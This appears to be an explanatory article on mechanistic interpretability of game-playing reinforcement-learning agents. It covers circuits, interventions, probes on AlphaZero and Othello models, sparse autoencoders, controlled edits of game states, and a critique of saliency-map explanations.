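# Finding and testing circuits inside a game-playing reinforcement-learning agent

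## Game-playing networks and what can be measured in them exactly

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act. The network receives a description of its situation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to increase that reward. Researchers have long tested the method on games, because a computer can play them millions of times and the score supplies the reward.

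Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Game-playing agents suit this work unusually well because an experimenter can read every connection strength, change any input or internal value, and look up the true state of play in the game program. Researchers still need experiments to learn what the internal numbers are for.

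### How an agent is built

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard framework. At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ according to its policy, π. The game then returns a reward rₜ and the next state. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the expected value of the sum rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy.

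The agent often receives only a picture of the state. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, into reinforcement-learning problems. By default, each observation is one screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours. The agent has 18 joystick actions, and the reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next.

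The network has layers of units between the observation and the action. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, usually the rectifier, ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the picture, so the same weights process every position. The grid of activations that one filter produces is a channel. A channel can therefore respond to a ball anywhere on the screen.

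*Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) lists the layers of a typical Atari network. The first has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move 4 pixels at a time. The second has 32 filters of 4 by 4, which move 2 positions at a time. The third has 256 units, each connected to the whole second layer. The network then outputs a probability for each action (the policy) and a single number (the value estimate).

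Such a network has no memory of its own, unlike a recurrent network, which carries some activations over from one step to the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Training starts with a network that plays badly and adjusts its weights in small steps. In the actor-critic scheme of Mnih and colleagues, one update follows the gradient of log π(aₜ|sₜ), multiplied by Rₜ − V(sₜ), the amount by which the return Rₜ exceeded the value estimate V(sₜ). An action that turned out better than the estimate becomes more probable in that situation, and one that turned out worse becomes less probable. A second update moves the value estimate towards the returns the agent obtained.

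The two outputs typically share every layer except the last. A unit in the middle of the network may therefore influence the moves, the prediction of reward, or both, and finding that a unit tracks the ball does not show which. The training rule rewards the play that the weights produce, regardless of how they produce it, and does not assign a meaning to any unit.

### A toy agent for Catch

Catch is about the simplest game that requires a decision at every step. A ball falls from the top of a grid, and the agent slides a paddle along the bottom row to catch it. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) includes Catch among its basic tests, on a grid of ten rows and five columns. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version in which the ball drops one square per step, the actions are left, right and stay, and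 a catch earns a reward of 1.

A hand-written agent for this game fits in a few lines. Let b be the ball's column and p the paddle's column, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The agent has two internal units and three action scores:

- h1 = ReLU(b − p)
- h2 = ReLU(p − b)
- score for right = h1; score for left = h2; score for stay = 0.5

The agent takes the action with the highest score. Suppose b = 4 and p = 1. Then h1 = ReLU(3) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(−3) = 0, so the scores are 3 for right, 0 for left and 0.5 for stay, and the paddle moves right. After three moves to the right, the paddle is under the ball, both units output 0, and stay has the highest score, its constant 0.5.

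On the way it passes through columns 2 and 3, where h1 is 2 and then 1, both above 0.5. Any constant between 0 and 1 would work equally well, because the columns are whole numbers.

Unlike a trained agent, the toy takes the game's variables as input rather than pixels, has no value estimate, and ignores the ball's row. Its author also built it without training, so they know what each unit is for.

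### Circuits and explanations

Olah and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. The field took the word "circuit" from their work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components or groups of activations, and its edges are the flow of information between them. In the toy agent, b, p, h1, the score for right and the connections between them form such a subgraph.

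A subgraph on its own explains little, and philosophers of science largely agree on what else an explanation needs. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), explaining a mechanism requires finding its components, the function each performs, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that the common contrast between a network's "inner" workings and its outward behaviour is misleading, since a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon.

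For a circuit, this means naming the parts, their connections, the role of each part, and the behaviour they are supposed to explain. We can't tell whether a circuit is complete until that behaviour is specified. For example, when b = 4 and p = 1, the agent moves right because right scores 3, while the other two actions score 0.5 and 0. An explanation of this choice has to include the other two scores, so pointing to h1 is not enough. Those scores can be left out if the behaviour to be explained is only the score for right.

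A full mathematical description of a network usually doesn't explain its behavior. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that such a description of a language model would be one gigantic composite function, useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that researchers in a sense already know all the low-level causal facts about deep networks, but that those facts give people no grasp of the principles at work. The toy agent is an exception only because its full description is five short formulas.

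### Reading and setting the numbers

The weights can be read directly. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) prints an entire Atari policy network as text and asks a language model to name the game from the numbers alone. The network has 128 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 18 outputs. Its 13,586 weights and biases are few for a neural network, but still far more than a person can take in by looking.

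How easily a network's weights can be interpreted depends on how they were produced. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compares a trained Breakout network with networks whose weights language models had written directly. The two written networks that played well used only 4% and 6% of their available weights, with median magnitudes of 10 and 30. The trained network used nearly all of its weights, with a median magnitude of 0.08. Other language models then translated written networks back into Python code without running them, and the programs matched the networks in every game state tested. The trained network's weights were just as fully available, but they weren't organized as clearly.

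An experimenter can also set the input. It can be a picture from real play, a picture from real play with the ball erased, or an arrangement that the game could never produce. The network will compute an output for any of them. The emulator can save the complete state of a game and restore it later, so an experimenter can return to the same moment as often as necessary.

The third kind of access is to the activations. The experimenter runs the network up to some layer, overwrites one or more activations, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Replacing an activation with zero or an average is called ablation, and replacing it with a value copied from another run is called activation patching.

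All such changes share one definition. Geiger and colleagues describe an intervention as replacing the function that normally computes a variable with a constant, while every other function in the model stays as it was. Write Y(s) for some output of the network in state s, and Y(s | do(H = c)) for the same output when the experimenter holds the part H at the value c. The effect of the intervention is then

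Y(s | do(H = c)) − Y(s).

In the toy agent, with b = 4 and p = 1, let Y be the score for the action "right". The intervention do(h1 = 0) lowers Y from 3 to 0, an effect of −3. The action "stay" now has the highest score, so the paddle does not move.

Finally, researchers can read the variables that the game program stores. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator gives access to all of them. A researcher can therefore record the ball's true position alongside every activation, use that position as a semantic anchor for the activation, or train a probe to predict it. The bytes are unlabeled, however, so someone must first find which one holds the ball's column. In a game that researchers program themselves, such as Catch, the variable already has a name. Bellemare and colleagues expected learning agents to benefit from receiving the memory instead of the screen, and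 were surprised that these agents did not outperform the image-based ones. They thought the screen carries structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits.

### What exactness covers

The effect of −3 above is computed, so it has no margin of error, and no unobserved third factor could have caused it. The same holds for a network with millions of weights, once the experimenter has dealt with a few sources of randomness.

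One source of randomness is the policy, which usually gives probabilities from which the agent samples its action. Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this randomness. Another source is the game. According to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), the dynamics of Atari games are entirely deterministic apart from the starting conditions, which depend on a random seed. Researchers often add randomness on purpose. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced "sticky actions", under which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. Randomness in the game doesn't change the effect of an intervention on a single decision, but it can change the effect on the score of a whole game. To measure that effect, the experimenter must either fix the seeds or average over many games, and an average over a sample of games is an estimate.

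Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one graphics processor gave identical bits, but changing the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, could change the result for an individual input.

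PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the software library's documentation, warns of another source of variation in convolutional networks. An optional feature times several convolution algorithms and keeps the fastest, but its choice may change between runs, even on the same machine. Users can turn this feature off and require deterministic algorithms, but results may still differ on other hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore separates determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from the stronger property of reproducibility across machines. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) traces part of the difference between machines to software libraries that choose different routines for different processors.

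In circuit research, rounding differences should rarely matter if the intact and altered networks are run on the same machine, with the same settings and batch size. The exception is when two actions are so nearly tied that a difference in the last digit decides between them.

Neuroscientists can usually record only some of a brain's cells and alter them only roughly, so unrecorded activity may always be responsible for what they observe. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that every unit and connection in an artificial network can be observed and manipulated, which is more than experimenters can do even with the worm *C. elegans*.

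### What exactness leaves open

An exact answer belongs to one change in one state. The toy agent is small enough to show how much depends on both.

| State | Intervention | Right | Left | Stay | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4, p = 1 | none | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | right |
| b = 4, p = 1 | do(h1 = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | stay |
| b = 4, p = 1 | do(h1 = 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | right |
| b = 1, p = 3 | none | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | left |
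| b = 1, p = 3 | do(h1 = 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | left |

Setting h1 to 0 stops the paddle in the first state, while setting it to 2 leaves the move unchanged. Both results are exact, but an experimenter who tried only the second could wrongly conclude that h1 doesn't affect the action, without seeing any sign of the mistake in the computation. The right replacement value depends on the question, and much of the argument over ablation methods is about how to choose it.

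In the state b = 1, p = 3, setting h1 to 0 has no effect, because h1 is already 0. The toy agent has only 25 combinations of b and p, so one can test them all. Holding h1 at 0 changes the action in the 10 where the ball is to the right of the paddle. An Atari console's 1,024 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰⁸ combinations. Most never occur in play, but far too many do to test them all, so any claim about how a part of the network behaves in general rests on a sample of states, even if each measurement is exact.

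The hardest of these questions is what h1 means. It could stand for the distance from the paddle to a ball on its right, or for the number of moves to the right that the paddle still has to make. In Catch the two numbers are equal in all 25 states, so no intervention on h1 can separate them, but changing the game can. If the paddle moved two columns at a time, the ball at b = 4 would be two moves away from p = 1, but h1 would still be 3, which favours distance. With a trained network, nobody has a list of the possible interpretations in advance.

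For this reason, "ground truth" here means only the exact effect of a specified intervention on a particular network, not the correct explanation. Lindsay observes that nobody knows the correct abstract account of a trained network beforehand. She counts this as an advantage when testing methods of analysis, since researchers who already know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. She proposes treating whatever an analysis suggests as a hypothesis and designing further experiments that could prove it wrong. If the hypothesis fails in an artificial network, the experimenter cannot attribute the failure to an unrecorded region.

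## Evidence from the game's variables

Game variables, such as the ball's column or the piece on each square, can help researchers interpret an agent's activations. If an activation correlates with one of these variables, it may represent that variable.

### Where the labels come from

In a board game, the labels are easy to produce because a short program can replay the moves and list the contents of every square. Atari games take more work because the bytes of the console's memory are unlabeled. For *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) consulted listings of the games' machine code that other people had annotated. They found and checked 308 variables in 22 games. Pong has six: the ball's two coordinates, the two paddles and the two scores. Breakout has 35, most of which record the blocks.

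A byte in memory does not always correspond directly to what appears on the screen. In Kangaroo, for example, the program works out the animal's position from several stored values. *OCAtari* (2023), a software package for 24 games, therefore converts the bytes into a list of objects with positions and sizes. To find the relevant bytes, its developers located the objects in the picture by colour, let agents play, and looked for bytes that correlated with each object's position. They also overwrote bytes and watched what moved. This sometimes failed because the game stores some results that it never reads again, so overwriting them has no effect.

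The developers then compared the objects listed in memory with those visible on the screen. With an agent that moved at random, an average of 94.6% of the objects in the memory list were also on the screen across the games. In Ms. Pac-Man the figure was only 77.9%, because the ghosts blink and stay in memory during the frames where they are invisible. If a network sees only the current frame, a label for an invisible ghost describes something missing from its input.

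### How to train and score a probe

A linear probe predicts a variable y from a list of activations z using a weighted sum, ŷ = w·z + c. The researcher records z and y over many frames, chooses w and c to make the errors small, and tests the probe on frames not used for fitting. The network's own weights don't change. If the variable is a category, the probe computes one such sum per category and predicts the category with the highest sum.

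Anand and colleagues trained one probe per byte to predict the byte's value from 256 possibilities, using 35,000 frames for training and 10,000 for testing. They dropped variables that hardly varied and made sure that no frame appeared in both sets. They scored the probes by F1. For a yes-or-no question, precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are right, recall is the share of true cases that the probe identifies, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For numerical variables, the usual score is r² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of y. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

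An intermediate probe score is hard to interpret, as the toy Catch agent shows. Across all 25 states, a linear probe on the agent's two units, h1 and h2, gets r² = 1 for b − p, the ball's column minus the paddle's, with weights 1 and −1. The best linear probe for the ball's column b alone gets r² = 0.5. No unit represents the ball's column, and the probe explains half of its variance only because b is one of the two terms in b − p.

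A score also needs controls, and the most informative is the same probe on an untrained network, because random weights preserve much of the input. Anand and colleagues compared ways to train image networks without rewards. Their networks were not agents, but their controls apply to agents too. Averaged over the 22 games, always guessing the most common value scored an F1 of 0.14, a probe on an untrained convolutional network scored 0.44, and a network trained directly on the labels scored 0.82. The untrained network's score varied by game, from 0.17 in Pong to 0.75 in H.E.R.O., so a score of 0.75 on a trained network would be far above the control in Pong but no better than it in H.E.R.O.

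Another control shuffles the labels among the frames, so that the labels no longer relate to the activations. If the probe still fits its training frames, it has memorised their labels, and it should do no better than guessing on new frames.

The last control is a probe on the raw pixels. On a dark screen with one bright ball, the ball's column is a weighted sum of the pixels, with each pixel's column as its weight. A linear probe can read it without any network, so finding it in the first layer is little evidence of what the agent has learned. A network can't add information about the game to its input, so a probe that does better on a later layer than on the pixels shows that the network has put the variable into a form that a linear probe can read.

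### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The largest study of this kind on a reinforcement-learning agent is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. The study tested whether human chess concepts could nevertheless be read from its network. The network has 20 blocks of convolutional layers, with 16,384 activations at the end of each, followed by separate outputs for the policy and the value estimate. In play, a search procedure runs the network on many possible continuations, but the probes examined only the network.

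McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a position. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position by adding up hand-written terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote 116 more themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The positions came from 100,000 human games, with duplicates removed. They trained a probe for every concept at every block and at many points during the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions. A penalty on the probe's weights drove most of them to zero, so each probe used only a small part of the network. As controls, they probed the input itself and tried to predict random numbers.

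The positions stayed the same throughout, so any change in a score had to come from the network. Many concepts began to be readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. From 64,000 steps on, a probe after the tenth block predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results.

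Concepts differed in where in the network they were most readable. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move became more readable all the way through the network, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. Threats in general and the difference in material were most readable in an early block of the trained network and much less readable later. Either later layers use these quantities and then discard them, or they re-encode them in a form that a linear probe does not detect. Probing only the last layer would have missed them. The count of each side's pieces was readable everywhere, including in the input and before training, so its readability is not evidence that the network learned it.

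Some of the probes' errors were also informative, because they showed where Stockfish's score was the wrong label for AlphaZero's network. Among the positions where the prediction of that score was furthest off, McGrath and colleagues found 12 where it favoured White too much. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore this because its search plays such exchanges out before scoring the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

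The study is frank about its limits:

- A probe restricted to few activations may miss a concept that the network spreads across the squares of the board. Concepts about pawns did worst, possibly for this reason.
- "Threats" in Stockfish mixes facts about the position with a judgement of how much each threat matters, so a low score could mean that AlphaZero's network weighs threats differently.
- No value of r² marks the point at which a network has a concept.
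- A high score may belong to some other quantity that goes along with the concept, and testing on new positions does not help if the two go together there as well.

An experimenter also can't always vary one concept at a time. If a queen shields its king from an attacking piece, the experimenter can't remove the chance to capture the queen without leaving the king in check. McGrath and colleagues therefore claimed to show only correlation, not causation, between concepts and activations.

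### Othello and the choice of variable

A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may lack the variable or the researcher may have picked the wrong one. The clearest example comes from a sequence model rather than a reinforcement-learning agent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of random legal moves. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The model was trained only to predict the next move, and was not given the board, the rules or a reward. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

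Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of units had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The network evidently represented the board, but apparently not linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

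Simple arithmetic explains the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. If the network stores m and t, a linear probe can't recover the colour from them, because no weighted sum of m and t equals their product in all four cases. A probe with an extra layer can compute the product itself, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded. The linear probes' 75% accuracy also fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

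*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. It argues that training would favour these labels because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.

The reported accuracies for the controls disagree. For linear probes on an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34% to 37%, but the error rates of Li and colleagues imply 71% to 73%. The lower figure is a poor baseline because always answering "empty" would be more accurate. Nanda and colleagues also give a better baseline, choosing the most likely content of each square at each move, which is right 61.8% of the time. The relabelled probe is far more accurate than all of these.

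### Matching single features to game facts

A probe starts from a game variable and looks for it in the activations. Researchers can also start from a single unit and look for the game fact that best predicts when it is active. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, researchers usually first break a layer's activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reproduces the activations through a much larger set of units. These units are called features, and only a few can be active at a time. A transcoder is similar, but it uses a layer's input to reproduce what the layer computes, rather than reproducing the activations.

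*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) applied both to a six-layer model of Othello on a 6 by 6 board. This model, too, learned from random legal games without a reward. The labels "mine" and "opponent's" again worked better than black and white, with 98.0% accuracy against 75.5%. Zhang then wrote roughly 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game, such as "square 8 holds an opponent's disc" or "the last move was on square 32". For each feature, Zhang used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from these descriptions whether the feature was active. The results for the transcoders were as follows.

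| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

The transcoders' near-perfect matches almost disappear with depth, while the sparse autoencoders' share declines more gently, from 35.8% to 6.8%. In layer 0, many features recorded that a certain square had not yet come up in the game. With the looser threshold of 0.90, the transcoders' share falls until layer 3 and then rises again. Zhang discounts the high figure for layer 5 because most of that layer's trees are too deep and complicated for a person to use as an explanation.

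The scores are also somewhat inflated for rules about rare features, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive cases for each feature. Suppose a rule identifies every active case but also wrongly labels 1% of inactive cases as active. In a balanced sample, its precision is 99%. If the feature is active in only 1% of positions in actual play, about half of the rule's positive answers there are wrong.

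The decline could come from the trees or from the descriptions. Zhang replaced each tree with a vote of 100 trees, which rarely helped. For 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the autoencoder features, neither method reached 0.90, which suggests that the list of 700 facts was missing some relevant ones. The deeper layers had more of these features. Part of the decline therefore reflects Zhang's choice of facts, as with the black and white labels in the larger Othello model. In six case studies, all from one game, changing some of the well-matched features changed the predicted moves as their descriptions implied.

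The corresponding work on a reinforcement-learning agent is smaller and has weaker results. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a deep Q-network with fewer than 880,000 parameters to play Ms. Pac-Man. The network gives each action a score that estimates its expected return. A sparse autoencoder then split the 512 activations of the last hidden layer into 2,048 features. About 80% of these were dead, meaning they were never active in 1,000 test games. DuPlessie interpreted several of the others by looking at the frames that activated them. One was active when Ms. Pac-Man moved left along the bottom of the maze, and it raised the scores for continuing left or turning up.

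DuPlessie concluded in a later talk, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), that the method had found fewer interpretable features, and more dead ones, than its use on language models had suggested. Across 24 networks, the best players consistently had about 400 to 550 live features. DuPlessie did not settle on a reason. The game may need no more features, the network may not represent more features in the layer than the layer has units, or the autoencoders may have failed to generalise. Judging features by eye makes it harder to decide between these explanations. Anand and colleagues had already labelled 17 variables in Ms. Pac-Man, so a researcher could score every live feature against them, much as Zhang did for Othello.

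### What an anchor adds

Someone who looks through the frames that most strongly activate a unit will nearly always find something the frames have in common. Using a game variable as an anchor requires the researcher to state the hypothesis first. The hypothesis "This unit is active when the ball is to the right of the paddle" predicts whether the unit is active in every frame of every game, including frames in which the unit should be silent, and can turn out to be wrong.

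Researchers can also use the game's variables to label any number of frames automatically. To study a rare situation, they can let the agent play until they have enough examples. They can then use the labels to find matched states, such as pairs of frames with the paddle in the same place and the ball in different columns. If the activation differs within such pairs, the paddle's position cannot be the reason.

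### How an anchor can mislead

A network can encode a variable that plays no part in its behaviour. If the toy agent had a third unit, h3 = ReLU(b), connected to none of the action scores, a probe could read the ball's column perfectly, but the agent would play exactly as before. A similar case occurred in Ms. Pac-Man, where one of DuPlessie's features was active only while the player was losing its last life, when the joystick has no effect and no more points are available. The feature shifted the action scores, but the shift could not affect the game.

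*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap on a larger scale in robots. The researchers studied four networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction to name a different object but left the scene as it was. In simulation, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet in the two networks the researchers probed, a linear probe could identify the newly named object almost perfectly.

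The opposite failure occurs when the agent relies on a quantity that the game does not store. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that learned representations often fail to correspond to the natural variables of their domain. In the toy agent, for example, a researcher with labels only for the ball's column and the paddle's column would get r² = 0.5 for each and might conclude that the agent had learned both badly, although it computes their difference exactly. Combining stored variables into new ones helps, but someone has to think of the right combination. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also encodes which discs the latest move has flipped, which they describe as unexpected.

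The most troublesome failure comes from variables that move together. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height closely tracks the ball's height in ordinary play. A unit that responds to the opponent's paddle will therefore also score well with the ball as its anchor, and vice versa.

Suppose a researcher studies the toy agent using only the first frame of each game, when the paddle is always in column 2. In those frames, h1 is above 0 exactly when the ball is in column 3 or 4, so the description "ball right of centre" has an F1 of 1. Over all 25 states, its F1 is only 0.7. The description fails, for example, when the paddle is in column 4 and the ball is in column 3, because the ball is right of centre but h1 is 0. It also fails when the paddle is in column 0 and the ball is in column 1, where h1 is 1 although the ball is left of centre.

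The paddle is in column 2 in every first frame, so neither recording a million more of them nor testing on held-out ones would reveal the mistake. The researcher needs frames that distinguish the two descriptions. Later play sometimes supplies them, but they may be rare in Pong. Editing the game state to move the paddle without moving the ball is more reliable.

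## Evidence from changing the input

An experimenter can edit what the agent sees to separate variables that change together in ordinary play. For example, if moving only the ball changes the agent's output, the output depends on the ball's position. Any further interpretation depends on how the experimenter made the edit and whether the agent could have encountered the edited scene in training.

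### Changing the picture or changing the game

The game program draws a picture from its stored state, and the network computes its outputs from that picture. An experimenter can therefore edit the picture directly, or edit the state and let the program redraw the picture.

Painting over the ball in a frame and changing its position in the game's memory can give different results. Painting leaves the ball in memory, so it reappears in the next frame, and the paint may leave a patch that the game would never draw. If the stored position is changed instead, the game draws the ball in its new place and play continues from there. But this can also affect other objects. In Pong, the opponent's paddle soon follows the ball, so to isolate the ball's effect, the experimenter has to compare the agent's outputs before the paddle moves. Many Atari agents also receive the last four frames at once, so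 the ball seems to jump if only the newest frame is edited.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) sorts edits by what they change. A distortion changes pixels but not the game state. A semantics-preserving edit, such as mirroring the whole Breakout screen, changes the state but keeps the relation under study. A "fat-hand" edit unintentionally changes something else that matters. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

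### Matched pairs

An experimenter can make a matched pair of states by editing one game variable in a state s to get s′. The effect of the edit on an output Y is Y(s′) − Y(s). In the toy Catch agent, moving the ball from column 4 to column 3 while the paddle stays in column 1 lowers the score for "right" from 3 to 2.

If two variables matter only in combination, the experimenter needs four states instead of two. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, used this design on an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Crafter gives 1 point the first time the player completes each of 22 achievements, including collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers made four versions of each state, with both a diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither. They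 excluded states in which the player already had the materials to make the pickaxe. The agent's value estimate was highest with both present in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

That ordering is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the network simply added a bonus for a visible diamond and another for a pickaxe. The version with both would still come out on top every time, although the network had learned nothing about needing one to get the other. A stricter test asks whether the diamond adds more value when the player has the pickaxe:

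[V(both) − V(pickaxe only)] − [V(diamond only) − V(neither)] > 0.

Another result from the study makes the simple bonus less likely. Replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered the value estimate in both early and late scenes for 89.1% of pairs, apparently because few first-time rewards remain once the inventory is full. If the pickaxe alone also lowers the estimate, simple addition would give "diamond only" the highest estimate. For water, Naderi and colleagues did compare differences. In 82.25% of cases, nearby water raised the estimate, and raised it most when the player was both thirsty and in poor health. All these tests concern the value estimate, and the agent's actions may depend on other calculations.

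### States the game could never reach

In Catch, the paddle starts in column 2, so the ball is never in the top row while the paddle is in column 0. An experimenter can still set up that state, but the network never trained on it, so its response may have little to do with how it normally plays.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of state. An agent meets on-policy states when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states can be reached by playing some other way. Unreachable states are valid under the game's rules but can't be reached from the normal start. To create unreachable states, the researchers wrote their own version of Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. When they filled in a single line segment before the game began, the agent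 started slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

This is good evidence that the agent generalises badly. It is weaker evidence about how the agent chooses its moves from the usual start, since the network may handle the unfamiliar state in a way that never matters in ordinary play. Yet experimenters sometimes need unfamiliar states to separate two variables that always change together. The best remedy is probably to separate them in several different ways and see whether the results agree.

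### Saliency maps and the stories about them

A saliency map colours each region of a picture by how strongly it affects the network's output. One common method blurs a small patch, measures how much the policy changes, and repeats this across the picture. Another uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes.

A map of how strongly each region affects the network's output doesn't show how the network uses that region. When the ball is to the right of the paddle, the toy agent's score for "right" is b − p, where b is the ball's column and p is the paddle's. Moving the ball one column right raises the score by 1, and moving the paddle one column right lowers it by 1. The map shows only the sizes of these effects, so it marks the ball and paddle as equally important. It would look the same for a useless agent whose score for "right" was b + p.

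Researchers nevertheless often used saliency maps to explain behaviour. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

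Atrey and colleagues made such explanations testable by writing each one in a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. They then edited the game state and checked whether the saliency changed as the explanation implied. They used agents trained with an actor-critic method and ran them in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the state.

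Atrey and colleagues first tested whether agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map is bright there. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. They found that the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The patch faded when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together did not preserve it either.

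In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. To test this, the researchers occasionally reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, so its play depended on the display. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and its correlation with the loss of reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map highlighted a relevant part of the screen but didn't show what the agent used it for.

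The last hypothesis was that enemies become salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlation stayed within 0.063 of zero for every enemy.

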